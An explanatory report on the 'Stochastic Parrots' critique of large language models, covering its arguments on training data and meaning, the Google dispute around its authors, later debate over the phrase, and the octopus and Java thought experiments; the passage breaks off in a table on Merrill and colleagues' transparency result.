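# The "stochastic parrots" critique of large language models and the claim that scale does not guarantee diversity

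## What did the 2021 paper argue, and what kind of system was it about?

"Stochastic parrot" is a metaphor for large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It likens them to a bird that repeats human speech without knowing what it means, and "stochastic" adds that their output is partly random. The phrase comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a review of the risks of building ever larger models. Its four named authors were Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington; Angelina McMillan-Major, a graduate student there; and Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's Ethical AI research team together until shortly before publication. They asked in their subtitle whether language models can be too big, and gave several reasons for thinking so. This report covers two of them: that a model trained only on text has no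 access to what the text means, and that a larger scrape of the web is not necessarily more diverse.

### What a language model is

Bender and colleagues defined a language model broadly, as any system trained to predict strings by estimating how likely a token is given the text before it or on both sides of it. A token is the unit that the model reads and predicts, usually a word or part of a word. Claude Shannon proposed such models in 1949, and from the early 1980s engineers built them into speech recognisers and translation systems, usually to pick the most likely sentence from several candidates.

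For a small example, Sánchez García and Gasser, in *Stochastic Parrots*, an article for the magazine Science for the People, took the English Bible as the whole of a model's training text. Seventy-five different words can follow "In the", and the commonest is "day". Suppose (these counts are invented) that "In the" occurs 1,000 times, with "day" next in 150 cases and "beginning" next in 20. The simplest kind of model just divides:

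P(day | In the) = 150 / 1,000 = 0.15

P(beginning | In the) = 20 / 1,000 = 0.02

To write text, a program rolls a 75-sided die weighted by these probabilities. If it lands on "beginning", the context becomes "In the beginning", and the program rolls again with the probabilities for that context. The probability of a whole passage is the product of all the steps:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

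Counting stops working once the context gets long, because almost every string of twenty words is new and has no count. Modern models therefore replace the table of counts with a neural network. The network has a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which it uses to compute a probability for every possible next token, even in a context that has never occurred before. During training, the network predicts the next token and receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 1.9 if that probability was 0.15 and about 3.9 if it was 0.02. Each training step then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty. Sánchez García and Gasser say such networks can use over two thousand words of context, compared with about eight for the most complex counting models.

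Doing this over a very large body of text is called pretraining, and the result is a base model. A base model continues text, so if the text is a question, the most likely continuation may be an answer, but it may also be more questions, as on an exam paper. Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, which means training it further on examples of instructions being followed, on people's preferences between answers, or on answers that a program can check. *Foundation Models in Robotics*, a 2023 survey, lists GPT-3 and GPT-4 among the models that developers have tuned with human feedback. In 2020, researchers usually just fine-tuned a pretrained model for one task, such as telling favourable film reviews from hostile ones.

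### The models of 2020

"Scale" covers the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the computation used in training. Bender and colleagues listed the parameter counts and training text sizes of twelve recent models, five of which serve as examples here.

| Model | Developer | Year | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Google | 2019 | 340 million | 16 GB |
| MegatronLM | NVIDIA | 2019 | 8.3 billion | 174 GB |
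| T-NLG | Microsoft | 2020 | 17 billion | 174 GB |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 175 billion | 570 GB |
| Switch-C | Google | 2021 | 1.57 trillion | 745 GB |

From BERT to Switch-C, the number of parameters rose about 4,600-fold and the amount of training text about 47-fold. The parameter count somewhat overstates Switch-C's effective size, because it is a "sparse" model, which uses only a small part of its parameters for any one token. GPT-3 uses all of its parameters for every token.

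These were base models, and few people had ever talked to one. BERT fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, which makes it good at sorting and matching text but poor at writing it. Google was using it to interpret search queries. GPT-3 can write. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's researchers gave it each task as plain text, often with a few worked examples, and left its parameters unchanged. They found that people had difficulty telling its news articles from human ones. Bender and colleagues published their paper in March 2021, more than a year and a half before the release of ChatGPT, which made such systems familiar. Their description of a language model as a system trained on string prediction accurately described the leading models of the day. Their paper could hardly have settled whether it also fits models with heavy post-training.

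### The dispute at Google

The paper was famous before most people could read it. Gebru approached Bender in September 2020, and they soon had a submission with seven authors, five of them at Google. In late November, according to Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, the Google executive Megan Kacholia told Gebru to retract it or remove the Google staff's names. Gebru offered to remove her own name if Google explained who had reviewed the work and how, and set up a more open process for later papers. Otherwise, she would leave after a transition. She also wrote to an internal mailing list accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices". Google ended her employment the next day. Gebru says she was fired, while Google says she resigned. Its head of research, Jeff Dean, wrote in an email reproduced in Platformer's *The withering email that got an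 ethical AI researcher fired at Google* that the company accepted her decision to go. They disagree about what Gebru meant when she said she would discuss "a last date". According to Alabama Public Radio's *Ousted Black Google Researcher*, Google took this as an offer to resign, but Gebru says she was only threatening to. Dean objected that the authors had given one day's notice of submission when Google required two weeks, and that they had ignored newer work on saving energy and reducing bias. Neither complaint about the content addressed the claim about meaning. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, alleging that she had taken confidential documents out of the company, and the published version lists her as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". It omits three other authors, whose employer required them to remove their names. Bender (2022) credits them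 in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, the slides for a later talk, as Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson.

### The argument, in order

Bender described the paper to UW News as the first exhaustive review of the literature on the risks of fast-growing language models. She and her colleagues ran no experiments of their own, so the strength of their argument depends on the studies they collected and how well they connected them.

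They began with the environmental harm of training large models. Training one model with an automated search for the best design had emitted an estimated 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person emits about five tonnes a year. They objected that the people most exposed to climate change, such as those in the Maldives, speak languages for which nobody was building such models.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also criticized the models' training data, which it called "unfathomable". It argued that size does not guarantee diversity, because the web over-represents some people's views and the collecting and filtering of pages narrows the range further. Social movements also change how people speak, and a model trained on older text may keep the older way of putting things, a danger the paper named "value-lock". After the Black Lives Matter protests, for example, Wikipedia's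 editors wrote or rewrote articles on past police shootings. A model trained on the earlier pages would miss those changes, and retraining is expensive enough that even large companies would probably not do it often.

Bender and colleagues also discussed bias that researchers had already measured, including a study that found BERT associates phrases about disabled people with more negative words. They wrote that such audits are valuable but cannot be complete, because an auditor has to know beforehand which groups to check, and the automatic tools for scoring "toxic" text tend to give higher scores to sentences that merely mention a marginalised group. They used the term "documentation debt" for the problem of datasets that are undocumented and too large to document afterwards, and proposed that developers collect only as much text as they can document. Under that rule, hardly any of the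 corpora in the table above could have existed in the form they did.

Bender and colleagues also criticized how researchers were directing their effort. BERT had set records on tests designed to measure language understanding, and many researchers then turned their attention to it. About 26% of the papers Bender and colleagues sampled from three leading conferences since 2018 cited it. They thought much of this effort was misdirected because getting language models to pass such tests took time away from developing methods that capture meaning and from building smaller, better datasets for more languages. They gave two reasons for denying that the models understood anything. The first was empirical. Researchers had found that the models were exploiting accidental cues in the tests, such as words that tend to go with the right answer. This is good evidence about BERT and those tests, but it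 can't show that no language model will ever pass a test without such cues. The second reason was theoretical. A language pairs forms with meanings, but the training data contain only the forms, so the models have no access to meaning. If this argument holds, it applies to every model of this kind. Bender had made it in 2020 with Alexander Koller, using a thought experiment about an octopus.

The paper's denial that large language models actually understand language was less provocative at the time than it later became. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) reported, as though it were uncontroversial, that most AI researchers agreed.

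Bender and colleagues argued that language models understand nothing, and that their output seems coherent because readers supply the coherence themselves. Speakers have something they want to convey, they share some common ground with their listeners, and each side keeps track of what the other believes. Readers do the same with an author they have never met, building a partial model of who that person is and what they meant. People cannot easily switch this habit off, so they apply it to machine text too. The paper's example is a set of questions about the Wagner group, the Russian mercenary company. Asked who leads it, GPT-3 produced a long, confident biography with dates, postings and a current place of residence. A reader naturally pictures someone who looked these details up, though according to the paper nobody did.

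"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot". It described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to statistics about how the forms combine, but "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". Later writers have interpreted the phrase in several ways, some much easier to test than others.

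The paper argued that putting such text into circulation leads to harm. A model that has learned stereotypes will repeat them, perhaps in stronger form, and its output may end up in the next model's training data. When a model is part of a system that classifies text or expands search queries, its biases affect decisions that the people concerned never see. Extremists could use a model to fill a recruiting forum with fake members and make a newcomer feel surrounded by like-minded people. Large models can also reveal personal information from their training text to someone who prompts them for it.

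The only case with an identifiable victim involves a translation error. In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" in Arabic as "attack them" in Hebrew. The case is a weak illustration of the thesis because it predates every model in the table and involves a two-word phrase. Bender and colleagues acknowledged that the phrase was short, but they worried that a more fluent system, translating longer passages, would remove the clumsiness that now warns readers of a mistake.

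"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" recommended that researchers plan before building, consult the people a system might hurt, report energy use, and imagine in advance that a project had failed and ask why. It did not call for a ban on large models. It acknowledged that they might help with some tasks, such as captioning speech for deaf people, and discussed whether developers could watermark synthetic text so that others could detect it.

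### Why the two main claims stand apart

The paper's claims about data and meaning are independent, so rejecting one does not weaken the other. This is easy to miss because the paper moves from data to meaning to harm, which can make each claim seem to depend on the one before it.

Even if the 2021 paper were wrong about meaning, and GPT-3 understood every sentence in its training text as well as a good scholar would, its knowledge would still have the same gaps as that text. OpenAI had filtered the web pages by their resemblance to a reference collection made up of Wikipedia, some books, and pages that Reddit users had linked to. Sánchez García and Gasser's Bible model has the same limitation on a smaller scale. It contains no information about the last two thousand years, and better comprehension would not supply any.

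The paper's objection that form alone does not yield meaning does not depend on its criticism of the training data. A corpus that represented every language and shade of opinion fairly would still consist of text, so the objection would apply to it just as it applies to Common Crawl, the archive of web pages that supplied most of GPT-3's text.

The claims about meaning and training data also need separate evidence. If an experiment showed that a model keeps track of the situation a text describes, that would count against the claim about meaning, but the training data could still be unbalanced. Similarly, an audit could show that a corpus leaves out most of the world's languages without showing whether the model understands the ones it includes.

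Some of the harms involve both claims. A racist paragraph does more damage when readers take it for a person's considered view, and that risk requires both skewed data and readers who assume a person wrote the text. But a biased component in a search engine causes harm even when nobody takes its output for a person's words, and Bender and colleagues noted that leaks of personal information do not depend on the text seeming coherent.

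"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" did not discuss whether understanding could reduce the effect of skewed data. A system that understood its sources might notice that they were lopsided and allow for it, as a historian does with the archives of a colonial government. But it could not restore opinions that nobody had written down or that a filter had removed before training.

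## What does "stochastic parrot" claim, and can it be tested?

Philosophers were comparing language models to parrots before Bender and Gebru began their paper. In July 2020 the blog Daily Nous published *Philosophers On GPT-3*, a group of short essays. In one of them, Rini (2020) predicted that bots would soon fill the internet, and that people would rarely bother to check whether they were dealing with another human or "an all-electronic statistical parrot". Rini described GPT-3 as a statistical abstraction of what millions of minds had written, and did not mean the parrot comparison as a dismissal. Justin Khoo, another contributor, came closer to the argument Bender would make, writing that bots speak only as parrots do, because they string words together without intending to communicate anything or knowing what the words express. Khoo concluded that free speech principles do not protect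 bots' output. That September, the computer scientist Stuart Russell used the phrase "randomized parrots". O'Toole (2022), in *Phrase*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, credited Bender with "stochastic parrot".

In an October 2024 interview, published as *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Bender said the metaphor was meant to make vivid that language models handle only the form of language. She now prefers to base it on the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, rather than on the bird, since real parrots undoubtedly have inner lives of some kind. This answers a common complaint, made by Gyges in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, that parrots make tools and pick five-step locks, so building one from scratch would be an achievement. Bender also recalled that she and her co-authors thought they were "on thin ice" with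 this part of the paper, because few people were using language models to write in late 2020.

The phrase spread with ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tweeted that he was a stochastic parrot "and so r u". Bender took this as belittling people to make the systems look better. The American Dialect Society chose the phrase as its AI-related word of the year for 2023, and its *2023 Word of the Year press release* defines it as a large language model that produces plausible text "without having any understanding". Others used the phrase more broadly. Language Log's *Stochastic popinjay and Perso-Arabic art / adab* reproduces the headline of a Wall Street Journal column that called it a name for AI, and a writer at Aftermath credited Bender with applying it to "generative AI", which also includes programs that make pictures and music.

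### Four claims under one name

People who call a model a stochastic parrot may mean different things by it. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, separates seven claims made under the label. Some, such as the claim that a system with fixed parameters cannot revise its beliefs, have little to do with the 2021 paper. Four claims cover that paper and most of what people have since taken from it, and they need different kinds of evidence.

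The copying claim is that models mostly reproduce passages of their training data. Kagan-Kans, in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, quotes a version from The New York Review of Books that says chatbots "regurgitate and rearrange fragments" of earlier writing. This is the easiest of the four claims to test. A researcher cuts a model's output into overlapping runs of words and searches the training text for each run. Frequent long matches in ordinary use would support the claim, and rare ones would count against it. The result depends heavily on the length chosen. Almost every word a novelist writes has appeared in print before, and so have most pairs of words, while a match of fifty words is nearly always a copy or a quotation. The researcher therefore also needs a baseline for how often people repeat one another. The test also requires access to the training text, which OpenAI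 did not make openly available for GPT-3.

According to the surface-statistics claim, patterns in which words occur together explain a model's behaviour, and the model has no internal representation of what the words describe. Suppose a story puts a key in a drawer and then has someone move the drawer's contents to a box. A system could answer "box" when asked about the key because "box" was the last container mentioned, or because it had kept track of where the key was. One test is to reword the story so that the two methods give different answers. Researchers can also look inside the network for a record of the key's location, change that record, and see whether the answer changes to match. If it does, that is evidence against the claim, at least for that task. Researchers have now run experiments of this kind. If a model fails once accidental cues are removed, that would support the claim,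 and Bender and colleagues cited such failures in BERT.

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* reads the 2021 definition as a description of a Markov chain, a process in which the next step depends only on the current state, and treats the claim as refuted because modern networks are not Markov chains. This is too quick. Any model with a limited context can be written as a Markov chain if the "state" is the whole context. With 50,000 possible tokens and 2,000 tokens of context, the number of states is

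50,000^2,000 ≈ 10^9,398

No table could hold a row for every possible context. It is an open question whether the network computes the probabilities using a model of the situation, and calling the system Markovian or non-Markovian does not answer it. Bender and colleagues knew that the models of 2020 were more than tables of counts. They contrasted older models, which usually looked back five words or fewer, with newer ones whose text seemed coherent over whole paragraphs.

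The no-meaning claim is that a system trained only on linguistic form has no access to meaning. Gyges argues that this is true by definition and therefore empty. If meaning is a link between expressions and intentions about things outside language, and the training data contain only expressions, then the premises already contain the conclusion and no performance could overturn it. Evidence can still show whether the claim applies to a particular system, since a developer's records can establish whether it learned only from form. The rest is a dispute over how to define "meaning", which better test scores won't settle.

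The reader claim is that people supply the meaning they find in a model's output and wrongly credit it to the model. There is little doubt that people supply meaning. Henry Shevlin, also writing for Daily Nous in 2020, had GPT-3 produce a mock interview with the late novelist Terry Pratchett. When the text turned into pleas for help, Shevlin felt a twinge of obligation, though he was quite sure that nobody was there. An experiment could measure this habit by showing people text from a program that certainly understands nothing, such as a word-counting model, and recording how much thought they see behind it.

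It is harder to show that readers are wrong to find meaning in a model's output. Readers also fill in meaning when the author is human, so this does not show that the text had none. If a model writes a computer program that passes its tests, that success cannot come from a reader's imagination, although it leaves open whether the model understood the program in Bender's sense.

### Is it only a description?

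In *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions* (May 2026), Bender wrote that the phrase "stochastic parrot" is a description, neither an argument nor an empirical hypothesis. Bender also wrote that it refers to language models, not "AI", and that it never implied verbatim repetition, because "stochastic" means that a model remixes its training text. Salvaggio, an artist and writer critical of the AI industry, reports in *On Flocks* that Bender has been tracking how people talk about the phrase and published the post in reply to several misconceptions.

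The 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues treats the leaking of training text as a separate risk from the one that gave the paper its title. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author, explained the phrase in a similar way in a 2026 post quoted in the discussion of *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*. She wrote that models are not designed for verbatim playback, and parrot "smaller spans of text" according to how probable they are as continuations. Evidence that models rarely copy long passages therefore doesn't contradict what the authors meant by the phrase, but it does contradict what many people mean when they repeat it.

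The point about scope is partly fair. The 2021 definition covers systems trained to predict strings, which leaves out a chess program or a face recogniser, and Mitchell's post also says that "AI systems" are not stochastic parrots. But Bender has applied the label to more than base models. In the 2024 interview she called the AI-written summary at the top of Google's search results "a stochastic parrot thing", and she applied the label to chatbots in *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot* (Bender, 2024), a lecture at Harvey Mudd College. Developers put chatbots through post-training, which the journalist Kelsey Piper has said the label doesn't account for.

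Gyges turns this into a dilemma. If the phrase covers only systems trained on string prediction, it no longer describes any leading model. If it covers today's assistants, people are applying it beyond the premises that supported it. The dilemma is a good one, though the narrow reading still fits assistants slightly better than Gyges allows, because they usually choose each token by a weighted draw and so are as stochastic as GPT-3 was. But their training also rewarded answers that people preferred or that passed a check, so statistics about how words combined in the original text no longer fully explain why they write what they do.

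Even if the phrase is only a description, it can be tested, because descriptions can be false. Calling a locked box empty describes it, and opening the box tests the description. The 2021 passage that leads up to the phrase says that a model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world", and could not have been, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. So the description came with a factual claim about how the text is produced and an argument for that claim. The paper also cited the experiments on BERT in support of its view, and it would be odd if later experiments could not count against that view.

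Some parts of the definition are easier to test than others. A base model is built to use probabilities learned from its training text, so that part is true by construction. Whether it works "without any reference to meaning" depends largely on the theory of meaning one accepts. Researchers can investigate whether it has a model of the world. "Haphazardly" is the weakest word in the definition, because training pushes the network towards better predictions. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also remarks on how coherent the results seemed.

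Someone could give up the statement about world models and defend the label using only the theory of meaning, but the label would then predict nothing about what a model can do. Bender has not always accepted that limit. She said in the 2024 interview that a model is always just working with likely next words, and that if the result is true or useful, "that's by chance". Taken literally, this is a prediction about performance. Guessing would give about 25 per cent on a test with four choices per question, so a model that reliably scores 90 per cent on new questions is not doing so by chance. She may have meant only that nothing in the system aims at truth. That is reasonable to say about a base model, but much less so about one whose developers rewarded it for correct answers.

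Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, gives the most careful defence of the disputed passage, taking it sentence by sentence. He accepts that a model has no communicative intent of its own, since a prompt starts it and its text carries out the intentions of the company that built it. On the phrase "any model of the world", he allows that a language model may be grounded in a model of *its own* world, a closed system built from patterns in how people write, but he argues that it has no contact with the state of *our* world. Even a chatbot that can look up whether a train has left is, in his view, only responding to more text.

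Read this way, the sentence can't be refuted by any discovery about a network's internal representations, because it is about where those representations came from. But it also becomes a much weaker claim. A dispatcher in a windowless office knows where the trains are only from a screen, and we don't usually say that the dispatcher has no model of the railway, although the dispatcher, unlike a language model, has presumably seen a train. Bender and colleagues wrote "any model of the world", which in its plain sense includes a model learned second-hand.

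Salvaggio finds it hardest to accept the paper's claim that the text is not grounded in any model of the reader's state of mind, because a whole industry now adjusts models to suit an imagined reader, partly through human ratings of their answers. The paper's reason is that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. He notes the easy objection that the web is full of people doing this, and answers it by saying that the data preserve the form of that sharing but not the intention behind it. This brings the argument back to the claim that the text has no meaning.

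He himself sums up a stochastic parrot as a system that produces fluent text without informed intention or accountability. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) also raises the concern that text will enter conversations with nobody accountable for it. But lack of accountability is a different kind of objection, because a model could answer every question correctly and still be unable to take responsibility for its answers. What to do about that is a question for law and institutions.

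### Complaints about the phrase

Some people who share the authors' worries have become wary of their metaphor. *On Flocks* describes Salvaggio defending it to a room of AI developers in San Francisco and realising that many people stop listening once they hear "stochastic parrots". He decided to step back from it when writing about agents, systems in which several models carry out tasks together. He also quibbles with "without any reference to meaning", since in media studies, for example, a model's text can refer to "meaning". Bender replied that it was "not unrelated to misogyny" that "stochastic parrots" had become such a shibboleth, and asked him to consider the privilege that let him walk away from the abuse. He agreed about the misogyny. His larger point was that serious critics' arguments had never depended on the systems being useless. Someone who finds a coding assistant helpful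 may still want to hear about the hidden labour behind it and its environmental impact, and insisting that it doesn't work is a poor way to start that conversation.

Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, want to keep the phrase but use it more exactly. They complain that one group of critics uses it to counter hype, while another treats each improvement in the models as a reason to soften the critique. They think both groups are arguing about whether language models work, when the important questions are in what sense they work and who bears the consequences. They argue that using the metaphor with "mechanistic precision" identifies what people give up when they hand over mental work. This use is defensible, but it assumes the surface-statistics claim, because Ray and Guest describe what the machine does as pattern-matching that substitutes for thinking.

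Others think the phrase has misled the public. Kagan-Kans argues that Bender's view is a philosophical definition, and that people who hear it third-hand mistake it for a finding about capabilities. He gives the example of the magazine N+1, which predicted in autumn 2025 that AI's progress would stall, a few weeks before three markedly stronger models came out. Gyges adds that believing these systems don't work makes it harder to address the harms that occur because they do. Students can hand in machine-written essays only because the essays are good enough, and the Chinese government's use of language models to monitor ethnic minorities would be no threat if the models failed at it.

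The 2021 paper is an unlikely source for the idea that language models are useless, because its scenario of extremists filling a forum with fake recruits requires text that convinces people. But the phrase lost much of its meaning as it spread. The dialect society's definition includes the lack of understanding but omits the argument about training on form alone. It is hard to tell how far this changed what people expect of AI. Kagan-Kans relies on quotations from left-wing writers and magazines, and on a social media post that drew more than 70,000 likes. This evidence shows that the idea is common in those circles, but not how many readers drew conclusions about capabilities from it, or how many would have doubted the technology anyway.

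## Can a system trained only on text learn what the text means?

Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, traces the argument that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning to a blog post and a reply to it, which set off a 2018 Twitter debate known as the Semantics Megathread. Bender and Koller (2020) developed one side of that debate in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), arguing that a system trained only on linguistic form "has a priori no way to learn meaning". "A priori" makes this a very strong claim. If it is right, a larger model trained only on form will fail for the same reason as a small one, and there is no need to test each new model to find out whether it understands.

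### Meaning as a relation

Bender and Koller count anything observable about language as form, including marks on a page, bytes in a file and movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation between forms and communicative intents, which are the things speakers want to convey or bring about:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, and E × I is every possible pairing of the two. M contains only the pairs (e, i) in which a speaker can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. "Open the window!" pairs with wanting the window open, but not with wanting to know when Malala Yousafzai was born. Understanding is the process of getting from e to i. The intent is always about something outside language, which may be a bank account or a world the speaker has imagined.

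A system trained only on text has the same problem learning what words conventionally mean as it has learning what speakers intend. Bender and Koller describe conventional meaning with another relation, C ⊆ E × S, which pairs each expression with the part of its meaning that stays constant across uses. Listeners use this constant part to work out what the speaker intends. When a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener knows by convention that the name refers to the emperor, but has to work out that the photographer wants a hand tucked inside the coat. Conventional meaning also needs an interpretation outside language, such as a way of checking whether a sentence is true of the world, and a system with only text doesn't have one.

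### The octopus and the Java program

In their best-known thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't visit the islands, but it is good at statistics, and over time it learns to predict how B will respond to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

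Small talk goes well, since a reply only has to fit with what came before. Next, A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for comments. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but it replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that when A wrote about similar things. A may well be satisfied, because she makes sense of the reply herself. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. To give a useful answer, the octopus would have to connect words to objects and reason about what the objects can do, which it can't.

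Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2. One of its answers was to punch the bear with a stick and then run to the store. They also had it complete "Three plus five equals", and got seven, six, ten, five and one reply with no number in it. They thought this problem was beyond any pure language model. That prediction failed the same year, when OpenAI presented GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, which could add two-digit numbers after seeing a few examples.

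The Java version of the argument is cleaner because it doesn't depend on inventing a way to use sticks. Bender and Koller define the meaning of a program in Java, a programming language, as the function that takes its inputs to its outputs. Suppose a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but never sees what any program does when it runs. Someone then asks it to run one. The model may have learned that a plus sign often stands between two variables, but nothing in the code indicates that the sign means addition. Bender and Koller agree that the test is unfair and say that this is their point. The task is impossible because the training data don't include what the programs do.

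Set out in steps, with the main replies marked, the argument runs:

1. The meaning of an expression is its relation to something outside language, chiefly what speakers want to convey by it. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, deny this.
2. To learn that relation, a learner needs evidence about what lies outside language as well as about the expressions. None of the four replies disputes this.
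3. Text alone does not supply enough of that evidence, however much text there is. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, deny this, and so do Piantadosi and Hill. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, work out conditions under which a version of it is true or false.
4. Therefore, a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning.
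5. If a system has not learned meaning, its words have only the meaning that readers give them. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, deny this.

The parrot metaphor depends on the argument's last step, which draws a conclusion about the value of a model's output from a claim about what the model can learn.

Bender and Koller cite research on children to support the demand for evidence from outside language. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. English-learning infants picked up the sound distinctions of Mandarin from brief sessions with a speaker but not from Mandarin television or radio. Toddlers learn a word better when they and an adult are paying attention to the same thing. These studies show how children learn, but not what is possible for a learner that can read more than any child will hear.

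### Does meaning need anything outside language?

Piantadosi, a psychologist, and Hill, a researcher at DeepMind, hold that a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts. Philosophers call this conceptual role theory. Their best example is the postage stamp. A stamp could be made of clear glass, be larger than a house, or exist only as an online record, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody who knows the term has considered every such object, so knowing it can't be a matter of knowing which objects it refers to. People know roughly that you pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. When credit cards changed what counted as payment, everyone could tell that a card would buy stamps.

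On this view the octopus knows part of what "coconut" means. It doesn't know what a coconut looks like, but the word can still mean something to it, just as "water" meant something to people for centuries before they knew that water was H₂O. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference, the link between a word and the thing it picks out, as one optional part of a concept's role. They also conclude that we can find out which meanings a system has only by examining how its internal states relate to one another, not from its training data or design.

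Some of Piantadosi and Hill's counterexamples fail. "King of San Francisco" is meaningful although no such person exists, but Bender and Koller never required a real object, since they allow intents about imaginary worlds. Piantadosi and Hill also use Frege's example of the morning star and the evening star, two names for Venus that people once took for two different bodies. This shows that meaning involves more than reference, but not that meaning is possible without reference. The stamp example is stronger, because there the relations seem to explain how people decide what the word refers to.

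The usual defence is that relations alone leave too much open. A text in which X lies north of Y and Y lies north of Z fits any three places in that order from north to south. Coelho Mollo and Millière, who disagree with Bender and Koller about much else, argue that indefinitely many networks of concepts are internally consistent, so something other than consistency has to explain why a speaker's network fits this world. They make a possible exception for words such as "and" and "or", whose meaning may lie entirely in how they combine with other expressions. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) rejects even this exception and maintains that a model's "and" has no meaning. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) adds that conceptual role theory has traditionally required sensitivity to how concepts combine and what follows from them. Evidence that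 a model places similar words close together would not be enough to show that sensitivity.

Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, goes further than Piantadosi and Hill. Following the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, he takes language to be everything that people say and write, and argues that a model uses "justice" correctly once it has learned the word's connections to "fairness", "law", "crime" and thousands of other words. But Mańczak held that although most words can be defined through other words, a few have to be taken as self-evident to keep the definitions from being circular. The octopus's problem remains for those few words, because calling them axioms doesn't explain how anyone comes to know what they mean.

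Much of this disagreement is about what counts as outside language. Piantadosi and Hill think of meanings as structures in people's minds, which are outside language in Bender and Koller's sense. Someone could therefore accept Bender and Koller's 2020 definition of meaning, replace intents with conceptual roles, and still ask whether a model can infer those roles from what people write.

### How much does text reveal?

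Piantadosi and Hill think that a system trained only on text can learn what the text means. Astronomers could work out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon because gravity produced those movements. In the same way, people's concepts produced the text, so a learner may be able to infer something about the concepts from it. They also cite a result in physics that a system moving in many dimensions can sometimes be reconstructed from a record of just one. These arguments show that having only the text doesn't by itself rule out learning about the concepts behind it, but they don't prove that a model trained to predict words does recover those concepts.

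Bender and Koller answer that speakers constantly form new intents, so an octopus that hadn't learned meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This assumes that a learner must either memorise or understand in their sense. A learner that had picked up general patterns connecting ropes, sticks and catapults could reply to new messages without storing the replies. Coelho Mollo and Millière remarked in 2023 that models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, and retold the story with an octopus that A might never detect. The original octopus had also only overheard two people chatting, while a model's training text includes a great deal about bears, rope and weapons. Much of the story's force comes from how little the octopus has heard, though Bender and Koller insist that the quantity of text is irrelevant.

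The Java case has a similar gap, which Bender and Koller acknowledge. Code on GitHub includes unit tests, short programs that check whether other code works. A test may contain the line

assert 2 + 2 == 4

which stops the program with an error unless both sides have the same value. Programmers mostly write tests they expect to pass, so these lines are evidence of what the code does. Bender and Koller reply that a learner which can recognise and interpret tests has "partial grounding in addition to the form", because its developer must have given it that ability. This is a risky reply. The tests are text like the rest of the code, and if they count as grounding, then an ordinary scrape of the web is not pure form.

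Merrill and colleagues asked how much a learner could learn from such lines. They gave an imaginary learner more help than any real corpus would. It can check whether any two expressions have the same value in any context it chooses. The answers are always correct, but it can make only finitely many checks per expression. To succeed, it must give each expression a representation that lets a second program, which can't make such checks, decide whether any two expressions have the same value in any context. Merrill and colleagues call this emulation.

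Whether the learner can do it depends on the language. They call a language strongly transparent if an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. In symbols, with ⟦e | κ⟧ for the value of expression e in context κ,

⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e⟧ for every context κ in which e is valid

Simple arithmetic is like this, since 2 + 2 is 4 wherever it appears. One method always works for such languages. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, queries whether each has the same value as the expression it is studying, and records the position of the first match. If the order begins 1, 2, 3, 4, the first match for both "2 + 2" and "1 + 3" is "4", so the learner records position 4 for each. The second program compares the positions and correctly reports that the expressions are equal. The search always ends because the list eventually reaches the expression itself.

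Most programming languages aren't transparent, because a name such as x can stand for different values in different places. Merrill and colleagues built a case where this is fatal. Take a family of languages that are all alike except for a secret number M, which may be infinite. Each program checks whether some ordinary number n is less than M. The learner wants to know whether this check always comes out the same as "True", and it tries a few values of n:

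| Value of n | Is "n < M" the same as "True" if M is 1,001? | And if M is infinite? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Yes | Yes |
| 100 | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 1,001 | No | Yes |

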